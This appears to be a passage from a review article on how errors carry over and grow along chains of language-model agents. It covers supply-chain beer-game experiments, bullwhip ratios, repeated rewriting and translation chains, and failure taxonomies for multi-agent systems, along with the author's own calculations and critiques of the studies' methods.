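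REPA's rank correlations were about 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted directly from the planted error to the final output. Part of the advantage arises because REPA accounts for the error's route through the agents. The direct fit pools cases where every agent receives the error with cases where only one does, and those have very different effects.

The matrices also helped to find faults. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, comparing each agent's behaviour before and after identified the disabled agent in only 43% of cases, because agents further down the chain had changed too. Subtracting the change that each agent had inherited raised this to 77%. In another experiment, they disabled one or two agents, which lowered accuracy to 17%. Restoring the one agent that REPA selected raised it to 31%, compared with 32% for the intact system.

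REPA uses the same matrices for every question, so it also makes a version of the constant-rate assumption. That seems adequate for ranking but not for predicting sizes. Across ten subject areas, the average rank correlation was 0.81, while the average error in the predicted sizes ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For questions about photosynthesis, the ranking was good (0.82) but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39. The matrices also need a fair amount of data, and Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 measurements per agent.

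A more basic limitation is that REPA estimates how errors travel, but not how often agents add new ones. It compares runs with and without a planted error, and predicts no difference if no error is planted. In the two-rate model, the rate of new errors is needed to tell a limit of 4% from one of 38%. Yu and colleagues present Lipschitz continuity only as a motivation for their method. Their matrices are averages fitted to data, so they don't supply the missing bound, and a single message could still have a much larger effect than the matrices predict.

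### When earlier errors make new ones more likely

A constant new-error rate also requires that agents don't get worse as errors pile up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for a single model working through many turns. The model has a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and each update counts as correct if it follows from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

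Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first update right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so the length of the text does some harm. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no more resistant to this effect. They argue that this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

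This can be added to the two-rate model. Suppose the new-error rate is i₀ when all the earlier outputs in an agent's context are right and i₀ + c when all of them are wrong, and that it rises evenly in between. If the share of wrong outputs in the context is about p(k), then

p(k+1) = i₀ + (r − i₀ + c) · p(k) − c · p(k)²

While errors are rare, the last term is negligible and r − i₀ + c acts as the gain. The effect of the history, c, can push the gain above 1, which r − i₀ alone can't exceed. For i₀ = 2%, r = 0.9 and an invented value of c = 0.3, the gain is 1.18, and the error rate climbs to 70% instead of settling at 17%. With r = 0.5 and the same i₀ and c, the gain is only 0.78, and the history raises the limit from 4% to 8%. So agents that often correct their inputs can tolerate errors in the history, but agents that rarely do may get much worse.

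For current models c may be close to zero. Sinha and colleagues found that models which reason before answering, as the strongest now do, were not affected by earlier mistakes in the history. They also managed far longer tasks. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 updates to a running total in a single turn, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four. This task is very simple, though, and a wrong total in the history is easier to ignore than a wrong conclusion in a well-written report.

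If each agent in a chain sees only the latest message, the problem doesn't arise, because there is no long history to imitate. But in Liu's experiment, the agents did much better with a full record of what had actually happened in the game than with a short note. A record of other agents' conclusions would also contain their mistakes, and whether it helps or harms depends on how large c is for the agents that read it.

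## Order swings in supply chains run by language models

The beer game is a simulated supply chain that management teachers have used since the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain (the factory decides how much to produce). Orders and deliveries each take a week or two. Each company pays 0.50 per week for every unit in stock and 1.00 per week for every unit it owes its customer. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees how much consumers buy.

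Supply chains run by language models are the closest existing test of string stability in language-model agents. The agents act in series, their outputs are numbers, the delays are fixed, and human players have produced decades of results. Orders also add up to stock, so the dynamics resemble those of vehicles. Errors travel up from the customers to the factory, but goods travel down, so a company that runs out of stock also disrupts the companies below it.

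The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings along a supply chain. The usual measure is the bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of either customer demand or the orders the company receives. Dividing by the variance of customer demand gives the total amplification up to that company, while dividing by the variance of the orders it receives gives the amplification at that company alone. Because variance is the square of standard deviation, a ratio of 4 means the standard deviation of orders has doubled, a gain of 2.

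### How forecasts amplify orders

Swings can grow even if every company follows a sensible rule. Suppose a company wants enough goods, in stock and on order, to cover demand for L periods, the time an order takes to arrive. It forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods. When the latest demand D(t) enters the average, the demand from p periods earlier drops out, so the company's target changes by (L/p) · (D(t) − D(t−p)). The company orders this amount on top of what it has just sold:

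order = (1 + L/p) · D(t) − (L/p) · D(t−p)

If demand is independent from period to period, the variances of the two terms add, which gives

bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of 2 and a four-period average, the ratio is 2.5.

The formula comes from a 2000 paper by Frank Chen and colleagues, which also covers longer chains. If every company forecasts from the orders it receives, multiplying the ratios of the stages gives a lower bound on the ratio for the whole chain. For four stages the bound is 2.5⁴, or about 39. The exact ratio in this example is higher, at 83, because the orders reaching the later stages are no longer independent from period to period.

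If all companies instead see customer demand and use the same forecast, each adds its own correction to the order it passes on. The lead times then add up to 8, and the same formula gives 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. With shared demand data, the swings grow roughly with the square of the number of stages instead of exponentially. They still grow without limit as the chain gets longer, whereas information from the leader can keep the swings in a line of vehicles bounded at any length.

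All of this amplification comes from updating the forecast. A company with a fixed target would order what it had just sold, so its ratio would be 1.

### Goods already on order

Human players produce the bullwhip effect even when they have little reason to update a forecast. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes and told all players how customer demand was distributed, but the effect persisted. A likely reason, suggested earlier in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), is that players neglect goods they have ordered but not yet received. If a company is 12 units short and orders the missing 12 every day until the first delivery arrives four days later, it ends up with 48.

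Most players are less extreme. Sterman estimated that the average player made up 26% of a shortfall at a time and counted only 34% of the goods on order. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses these estimates as a benchmark. In a simulated chain where every company ordered this way, the bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand rose from 0.75 at the retailer to 1.32, 2.48 and then 3.76 at the factory.

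Neglecting goods on order does much less harm if the company corrects its stock slowly. Suppose deliveries take four days and the company ignores everything on order. If it makes up a fraction α of the shortfall each day, the shortfall g develops as

g(t+1) = g(t) − α · g(t−3)

The gap shrinks to zero without overshooting if α, the fraction made up each day, is at most 27/256, or about a tenth. This is an example of the slack that we compared with a vehicle's time headway. A player who makes up 26% of the gap a day is well above this threshold and must count much of what is already on order to avoid overshooting.

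### Language models against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles and compared their costs with those of student teams. In 20-week games, 11 teams had an average cost of 3,207. The best set-up, a small model called Qwen-3 4B with shared demand data and a spending limit, averaged 652, which is 80% less. (An appendix lists these results under the name of an older model, Qwen2.5 3B.)

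A few disastrous games raise the human average a lot, even though Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth team with a cost of 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735, and the best team's was 695.5. The best set-up's cost was 62% below the median team's and slightly below the best team's. GPT-5 mini without any help had a cost 33% below the human average but 23% above the median team's. Some older models did far worse, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which had an average cost of 11,743.

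The averages also hide how much the models' results varied. In 25-week games, each set-up played 30 times with identical prompts and customer demand:

| | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
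| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

### Different orders in identical games

This run-to-run variation grows along the chain. In week 15, for example, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs of Qwen-3 4B, but the orders of companies further up differed a lot. The variation also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock that later decisions depend on.

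To separate this variation from the ordinary bullwhip effect, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance from demand + variance from decisions

The first part is how much the average order differs between demand patterns, with each average taken over many runs with the same customer demand. The second part is the variance between runs with the same demand. When customers bought exactly 4 units every week, the first part was zero, but orders still varied between runs, and this variation increased up the chain and over time.

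A linear model shows how small differences in decisions can grow. Suppose each agent's target for stock and goods on order shifts at random by an amount with variance σ². An agent that raises its target by 5 for one week orders 5 units more that week and 5 fewer the next, so the shift adds 2σ² to the variance of its orders. Every later stage then multiplies the variance by at least a factor Γ, which depends on the lead time and the forecast. After k stages, the variance from decisions is at least

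2σ² · (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹)

For Γ = 2.5 and four stages, the variance of the factory's orders is about 51σ². If each agent's target typically shifts by one unit, the factory's orders typically vary by more than seven units.

The usual remedy for random answers is to ask the model several times and use the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 samples per order, but it did not reduce the variation between runs. Using the median gave similar results. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy and makes systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring goods already on their way, and that taking more samples only repeats these mistakes.

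This explains high costs better than it explains differences between runs, since a mistake the model always makes would affect every run the same way. Amplification along the chain can't fully explain the result either, because in the linear model, cutting σ² to a tenth at every agent also cuts the variance at the factory to a tenth.

We think it's more likely that the model often gives very different orders with nearly equal probability. If 60% of its answers are one order and 40% are another, a vote of 100 still picks the less common order about 2% of the time, and a 25-week game has 100 decisions. At 52% to 48%, the vote picks the less common order about one time in three. Taking the median is no better, because with two competing answers it is the same as the majority. Averaging the proposed orders would be a better test, since the average of 100 independent samples varies much less.

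Training and spending limits worked better. Long and colleagues simulated groups of games with random demand and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than comparable decisions in the same group. They trained one model on all four roles and used copies of it as agents. The training lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 40% and halved its relative variation. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs made the chain's costs higher than with the untrained model.

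Long and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the whole chain's costs. However, their most successful version of joint training also judged each decision by the agent's own later costs. The benefit may therefore come mainly from training one model on all four roles, which separate companies could do by pooling their data.

The spending limit needs no training. It caps each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand, which stops an agent from placing huge orders when it runs out of stock. In the 20-week games it lowered costs by 3% for Qwen-3 4B, 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. But to set the limit, a company has to know roughly how much customers will buy, and a limit that is too tight would prevent it from responding to a real rise in demand.

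### What agents gain from shared information

Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs for all four models that Long and colleagues tested, by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 38% for GPT-4o mini. This fits the prediction that shared demand data slows the growth of swings. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a lot, but more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods on order helped little and often made the swings worse.

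Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, found that sharing stock data reduced order swings. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units, and each set-up ran 32 times. Order variance increased up the chain with every model, but it was lower when all agents could see the stock and unfilled orders of every company. The median variance fell by 10% to 41%, depending on the model, and the average by 31% to 56%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding extreme runs.

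The two studies used different demand patterns, which may explain part of the conflict. In the standard game that Long and colleagues used, customers buy 4 units a week at first and then 8. A factory that knows customer demand can tell that a rise in orders reflects a real rise in demand. When demand varies randomly around a constant average, the latest figure is a poor guide to future demand, and other companies' stock levels help more because they show why those companies are ordering.

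The prompts may also explain some of the improvement. When Jiang and colleagues shared the data, they also told the agents to use it to make "globally optimal decisions". Without shared data, they told the agents to decide based solely on their own local state. A fair test would give the same instruction in both conditions. With or without shared data, the agents gave too little weight to goods on order, so sharing data reduced the swings without correcting this error.

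Replacing one agent with a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents had no shared information, a stronger model in the role of wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that company's own costs but raised order variance and the chain's total cost. A stronger model as retailer moderately improved results, perhaps because every other company depends on the retailer's orders. Total cost was lowest when all four roles had strong models and shared information.

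Sharing data with one neighbour may be enough in a four-stage chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), letting only two neighbouring companies see each other's data helped the chain about as much as full sharing. Using stronger models for both companies in such a pair also made a chain of Llama 3.1 8B agents much more stable. The sharing result doesn't contradict the vehicle results, in which a limited communication range slows error growth without stopping it, because two companies are half of a four-stage chain. A longer chain would be a better test.

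Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, also found that sharing information reduced the bullwhip effect, and their results show that testing one agent can reveal little about a chain. They first tested five models on a simpler problem, in which a single seller orders stock for one period at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the only model that completely avoided the common human mistake of ordering too close to average demand. In the beer game, it had the worst bullwhip effect of the five. The standard deviation of orders was up to 29 times as large at one stage as at the stage below (over 800 times as a ratio of variances). With shared information, GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero because it began to copy its partners. An agent that hardly varies its orders has a very low ratio, but it would also fail to respond to real changes in demand.

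It is harder to say whether language models cause larger swings than people do. In the human data that Jiang and colleagues cite, the median order variances are about 20 and 31, similar to those of their agents. But the averages are 8,434 and 1,148, because a few human teams placed enormous orders. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports a similar mismatch across nine operations experiments, in which older models usually reproduced the direction of a human bias but not the spread of human answers. Simulations with such models may therefore miss the rare extreme results that dominate human averages.

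### Large swings in one game, small swings in another

The largest swings among recent models come from Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, who tested three small models in a 12-period game. Orders took three periods to arrive, and companies lost any sales they couldn't fill at once. These are the average bullwhip ratios relative to customer demand in games without a disruption:

| | Retailer | Distributor | Factory | Supplier |
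|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats the incoming order | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Standard rule with an updated forecast | 5.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 30.0 | 65.1 | 130.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 52.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 13.1 |

When a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods, the highest ratios were 25 at the retailer and 179 at the supplier. Much of the variation came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no fixed cost per order to justify this.

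The ratio can be high even when the links don't amplify what they receive. With Luna, the retailer's orders varied 12.7 times as much as customer demand, but the ratio barely changed further up the chain. In the earlier recursion's terms, Luna's retailer added a large new error, and later agents passed it on with a gain close to 1. With DeepSeek, the ratio roughly doubled at two of the three later links.

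Three runs per condition are also far too few to compare models. Amar repeated the games with the fire, using the same customer demand and prompts. In one game, the supplier's ratio for Luna was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second. No model call failed in either run, so the model's random sampling must have caused the 17-fold difference.

Failed calls also made the swings larger in the first round. Of DeepSeek's 288 calls, 22 produced no valid order, and the simulation treated each as an order of zero, indistinguishable from a decision to order nothing. Amar reduced the failures to seven in the second round, whose results appear in the table, and now reports them separately.

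Joo and colleagues obtained very different results with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Without a disruption, the average bullwhip ratio relative to customer demand was below 1 at every stage for all four models. The set-ups compare as follows:

| | Amar | Jiang and colleagues | Joo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | three small models from 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | two Claude 5.5 and two GPT-6 models |
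| Customer demand | 12 ± 3 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Agent's goal | own company's score | own company's cost | cost of the whole chain |
| Order variance relative to customer demand, without a disruption | 7 to 130 | about 2 to 3.5 (median) | below 1 |

Part of the difference arises because the bullwhip ratio divides the variance of orders by the variance of customer demand. An agent that alternates between ordering nothing and ordering twice the average demand has an order variance equal to the square of that average. When demand ranges from 0 to 8, with an average of 4 and a variance of 6.7, this agent's ratio is 2.4. In Amar's game, average demand is 12 and its variance is at most about 9, so the same behaviour produces a ratio of at least about 16. Bullwhip ratios from games with different customer demand are therefore not directly comparable.

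This can't explain why Jiang and colleagues' results differ from Joo and colleagues', because their games had the same customer demand and the same delays. The later study used newer models, and its agents also knew the distribution of demand, saw their goods on order and had a record of all previous days. Knowing that average demand is 4 gives every agent a reference that doesn't depend on other agents' orders. But Croson and Donohue's human players also knew the distribution, so knowing it isn't enough to prevent swings. The two language model studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

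The agents' ordering habits may help explain these results. Joo and colleagues estimated how each model responded to its stock and to goods on order. Terra, Sol and Opus made up 13% to 28% of a shortfall per day, about as quickly as Sterman's players, but they counted 47% to 90% of the goods on order, compared with 34% for the players. Sonnet counted at most 27% but made up only 6% to 8% of a shortfall per day, below the threshold of about 10% calculated above. Counting more of the goods on order and making up shortfalls more slowly should both limit overshooting, but with only four models, the evidence is suggestive at best.

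Small swings did not always mean low costs. In normal conditions, the Terra chain cost only 4% more than a chain that followed a fixed-target rule, but the Sonnet chain cost 77% more, mainly because it held more stock. The ratio could also rise towards the factory while staying below 1 at all four stages, in which case a longer chain might amplify demand.

### A warning that every agent receives

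The main experiment by Joo and colleagues shows a drawback of shared information. In the experiment, a typhoon might close the port where the importer, the third company in the chain, receives its goods. All four companies received a warning that the port had a 50% chance of closing for three days. Four days later, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%.

With simple ordering rules, the warning lowered expected costs slightly if only the importer stocked up and its extra order was half the expected shortage. If every company stocked up by the full expected shortage, costs rose by more than 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler took stock away from the importer before the port closed. The Sol, Opus and Sonnet agents made a similar mistake. They ordered roughly two to four times as many extra units as a rule under which only the importer covers the expected shortage, and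 their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too.

The warning raised average costs in all four chains, from 17 for Terra to 169 for Sonnet, although the increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Sonnet did badly even when the port actually closed. Its wholesaler drained the importer's stock, and the importer's unfilled orders tripled. During the closure, the importer also ordered about 2 extra units per day, which could arrive only after the port reopened. When the port closed after an update that made closure more likely, the bullwhip ratio at Sonnet's importer rose to 1.47.

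## Experiments on chains that pass text and code

Orders in a supply chain are numbers, so researchers can measure amplification directly from the variance of the orders. When agents pass on text or code, researchers need a more careful experiment to distinguish an error that grew along the chain from mistakes the agents would have made anyway.

### What a valid test requires

The experimenter must insert a known error at a known link. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a wrong final answer came from an early mistake that grew or from a new mistake by the last agent. The same agents must also do the same task without the inserted error, because some of their outputs would be wrong anyway. If outputs can only be right or wrong, the shares of wrong outputs in the two sets of runs give the carry-over rate and the new-error rate of the link after the insertion.

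Because of run-to-run variation, the experimenter needs several runs of each kind, and pairs of runs without the error serve as a baseline. If the output is a number and the inserted error doesn't change the amount of random variation, then

(effect of the error)² = mean squared difference (with vs without) − mean squared difference (without vs without)

If the typical difference is 11 in the first comparison and 10 in the second, the effect of the error is √(121 − 100), or about 4.6. An experimenter who skipped the second comparison would report 11. Small effects also take many runs to detect. Detecting a rise in wrong answers from 20% to 25% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 independent runs of each kind.

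A single chain length can't show whether the effect keeps growing. In the forecasting chain described earlier, a brief error was still smaller than its original size at the tenth agent but larger by the fifteenth. Chains of different lengths should use the same models and instructions, since otherwise a longer chain may also end with a better or worse agent.

Finally, the experimenter has to track the error at every link, because it can do harm before a later agent corrects it, or change form as in the Boeing report. Few experiments meet all these requirements. For example, Singh and Pawar planted errors in their financial pipeline and measured them after every stage, but always used four agents.

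### A falling hallucination score

In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every agent received the original question and all earlier answers. A hallucination score from 0 to 1 measured how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported the claims in an answer. In three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as later agents filtering out errors.

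However, the model also changed along the chain. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for all first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B's exactly matches the average for all third answers, so GPT-5.3 must always have gone first and LLaMA third. The score may have fallen partly because LLaMA writes answers that score lower. Comparing the shorter chains with the longer ones has the same problem, since DeepSeek-V3 wrote the final answer in the shorter chains and LLaMA wrote it in the longer ones.

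A further experiment with three-agent chains tried all six orders of the models:

| Last agent | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last. This drop of about 0.09 is a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment. Revising earlier answers seems to help, but much of the remaining drop probably comes from LLaMA.

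Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains. According to Jamshidi and colleagues, agents that remove doubtful claims also remove correct details or replace them with safer, vaguer statements. The researchers matched claims between consecutive answers and found that the next agent corrected 35% of them and deleted 11%. Another 4% were correct before the next agent made them wrong or needlessly removed them. About half remained errors in some form, including 7% that got worse.

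That explanation is plausible, but the order of the models also matters. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.79 whether it went first or last, so most of the drop may reflect LLaMA's style.

Deletion can make a hallucination score misleading. Suppose an answer contains six right claims and four wrong ones, and the next agent deletes three of each. The share of wrong claims falls from 40% to 25%, although the agent has corrected nothing and has removed half of the right claims. A better measure would be how many facts from a fixed list are right, wrong or missing at each link.

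The hallucination score in this experiment isn't the share of claims that are wrong. In its rule-based part, a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly and has no similarity to known hallucinations still scores 0.25 if the formula weights support and similarity equally. This helps explain how the first answers could score 0.42 for hallucination and be 79% accurate.

The paper announces tests with inserted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but reports no results for them. Its "amplification factor" of 0.644 is the last agent's score divided by the first agent's. This ratio measures how average answer quality changed, and it could be the same whether a chain corrected early errors or replaced them with new ones.

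### Texts rewritten many times

When agents only have to preserve a text, any change in meaning from the original is an error. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English documents into other languages and back 100 times. A judging model split each result into single statements and checked them against the original. In one original document, a lorry driver whose load had destroyed a £50,000 car was fined. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

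Chains through French, German or Dutch lost facts slowly, and chains through Thai lost them fastest. In the hardest chains, which passed through four other languages in every round, only 5.4% of the statements agreed with the original after ten rounds and 4% after 100. Nearly all the damage had happened in the first tenth of the chain. (The paper summarises these chains with an average gradient of −0.038. This can't be the loss per round, because 100 such losses would add up to 3.8 on a scale that ends at 1.)

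The amount of randomness in the models' output made a large difference. With almost no randomness, Llama-3.1-8B lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation through French and then hardly any more. At a temperature of 1, which makes output more random, accuracy kept falling. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the loss. When the models rephrased English text instead of translating it, they lost facts more steadily, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

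Newer models still change what they rewrite. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text sounds more or less certain after up to five rewrites. In one example, a radiology report mentions a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the rewritten version presents it as the cause. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of medical sentences sounded more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain barely changed. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

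If every rewrite had made a fifth of the remaining medical sentences more certain, 67% would have changed after five. The measured share was lower, which suggests that some sentences are less likely to change, but five rewrites are too few to show when the changes would stop. Certainty is also hard to judge. People agreed only weakly about which of two texts sounded more certain, although the judging model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched their average opinion better than a typical person did.

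Using a larger model barely helped. In a single rewrite, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27% of medical sentences, compared with 29% for Haiku. Switching off randomness made these changes more frequent, mostly towards greater certainty, although it had protected facts in the translation chains. One explanation is that less randomness reduces accidental errors but leaves a model's bias in place.

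Instructions could help more in a long chain than in a single rewrite. Belem and colleagues told models paraphrasing scientific findings to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty. The share of paraphrases with changed certainty fell only from 51% to 40%, but shifts up and down became about equally common. This could matter more in a long chain because a bias builds up faster along it than random errors do. The experiment tested only single rewrites.

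### Growth without limit and drift to a wrong result

A share of wrong statements can't exceed 100%, so string stability is almost guaranteed when errors are measured this way. The translation chains in which only 4% of the statements agreed with the original had become stable. For text, it is more useful to measure the level at which errors settle and how quickly they reach it. Errors such as a wrong order or a wrong sum of money can still grow without limit.

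Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for the points at which texts settle. Six models rephrased, took inspiration from or continued 20 texts for 50 steps, five times per text. Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted

value after 50 steps = I + s · initial value

If the same relationship holds for every further 50 steps and s is between −1 and 1, the value approaches I / (1 − s). The paper calls this point an attractor, with strength 1 − |s|. The equation is the earlier recursion for errors that have a size, where s is the gain of the whole 50-step chain and I is its accumulated bias.

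As an invented example, take s = 0.2 and I = 400 for the length in characters:

| Initial length | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 440 | 488 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 800 | 560 | 500 |

An error of 100 extra characters inserted at the start would shrink to 20 after 50 steps, but the texts with and without it would both end up at about the same wrong length. As in the two-rate model, measuring how an inserted error fades doesn't reveal the errors that agents add themselves, so an experimenter also needs to compare the undisturbed runs with the correct result.

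Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. It was stronger when the task left more freedom, and strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero. However, the existence of an attractor is not very informative by itself, because even if the final texts had nothing to do with the initial ones, s would be 0, which counts as the strongest possible attractor. A single point can also describe the final texts poorly. With both Llama 3 models, positivity gathered around two separate values, and fitting a straight line can place the attractor between them, where few texts end up.

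Results after one step can be misleading about a longer chain. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine. A developer who compared toxicity after only one step would choose the wrong model for a long chain.

Even the wording can start to repeat when models rephrase a text over and over, as Geng and colleagues found. Random sampling delayed or prevented this repetition, though some sentences still recurred, even when GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns rephrasing. Whole paragraphs rarely repeated exactly within 50 rounds, but single sentences inside them often did.

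Measured against the requirements for a valid test, the main experiments compare as follows. All four followed the text at every step.

| | Inserted error | Chains per text or subject | Longest chain with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamshidi and colleagues | announced, no results | 50 | 3 agents |
| Mohamed and colleagues | none | 1 | 100 rounds |
| Perez and colleagues | none | 5 | 50 steps |
| Belem and colleagues | none | 1 | 5 rewrites |

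The rewriting experiments are good evidence that agents' own errors build up when no agent sees the original. They can't separate the carry-over rate from the new-error rate, because a statement that is wrong after ten rounds may have become wrong in any of those rounds.

### How many failures are passed-on errors?

Recorded failures could show whether growing errors matter in practice. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems on programming, maths and general tasks. One of the systems, ChatDev, writes software with agents that play different roles in a software company. Six experts studied 150 runs in detail and derived MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of failure. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. In a comparison, it found 77% of the failures that people had marked.

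The shares of the 14 types add up to 100%, so they can be regrouped:

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the task's requirements or the agent's role | 13% |
| Repeating steps, losing context or not noticing that the task is finished | 31% |
| Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification | 10% |
| Restarting the conversation, drifting off the task or acting against one's own reasoning | 23% |
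| Stopping too early | 6% |
| Missing, incomplete or wrong checks | 17% |

MAST has no category for an error that one agent picked up from another. Its labels describe what an agent did wrong, and the same event can often be described in two ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a forecasting pipeline in which the later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance. In MAST this is an inadequate check, but it is also an error passed from one agent to another.

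Many of the failures in the last row are probably of this kind, because a check can only miss an error that already exists. Errors in the other rows may also have been passed on. For instance, an agent that acts against its own reasoning can hand a wrong result to the next agent. The 17% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for passed-on errors.

Bad specifications are also hard to count, because Cemri and colleagues attribute the failures in the first row to unclear prompts, poor system design or the limits of the model without separating the three. Miscommunication in the narrow sense accounts for about 10% of failures. The clearest result is that in about a third of failures, agents repeat steps, don't notice that the task is finished or stop too early. These failures can happen without one agent passing a false statement to another, so error amplification explains them poorly.

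Some failures are just formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025), a software collection for comparing multi-agent systems, examined an unusually bad case in which the AgentVerse system used a small Qwen model. On maths problems, 57% of the failures were answers in the wrong format.

To count passed-on errors properly, researchers could reverse the inserted-error test by correcting the first error in each failed run and rerunning the remaining steps several times. Rerunning those steps equally often without the correction would show how many runs succeed by luck.

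Cemri and colleagues came closest to such evidence by changing ChatDev and measuring its success on programming tasks. Clarifying the agents' roles, so that the chief executive agent had the final say, raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check of the program against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. ChatDev's earlier reviews were superficial. In one case, the reviewing agents approved a chess program that compiled but failed in use, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The gains amount to three and five extra tasks out of 32, so the difference between the two changes could easily be chance.

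The shares may also have changed since then. Most of the runs used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or older models, and the types of failure varied a lot between systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. When agents work for different people and keep private information, some failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as when an agent never discovers that another agent has an ability it needs.

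## Loops, central agents and group discussion

In a loop of agents, every round can multiply an error by the same factor. In April 2011, for example, two booksellers' pricing programs had each raised the Amazon price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, to more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why by watching the two prices change from day to day, as he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

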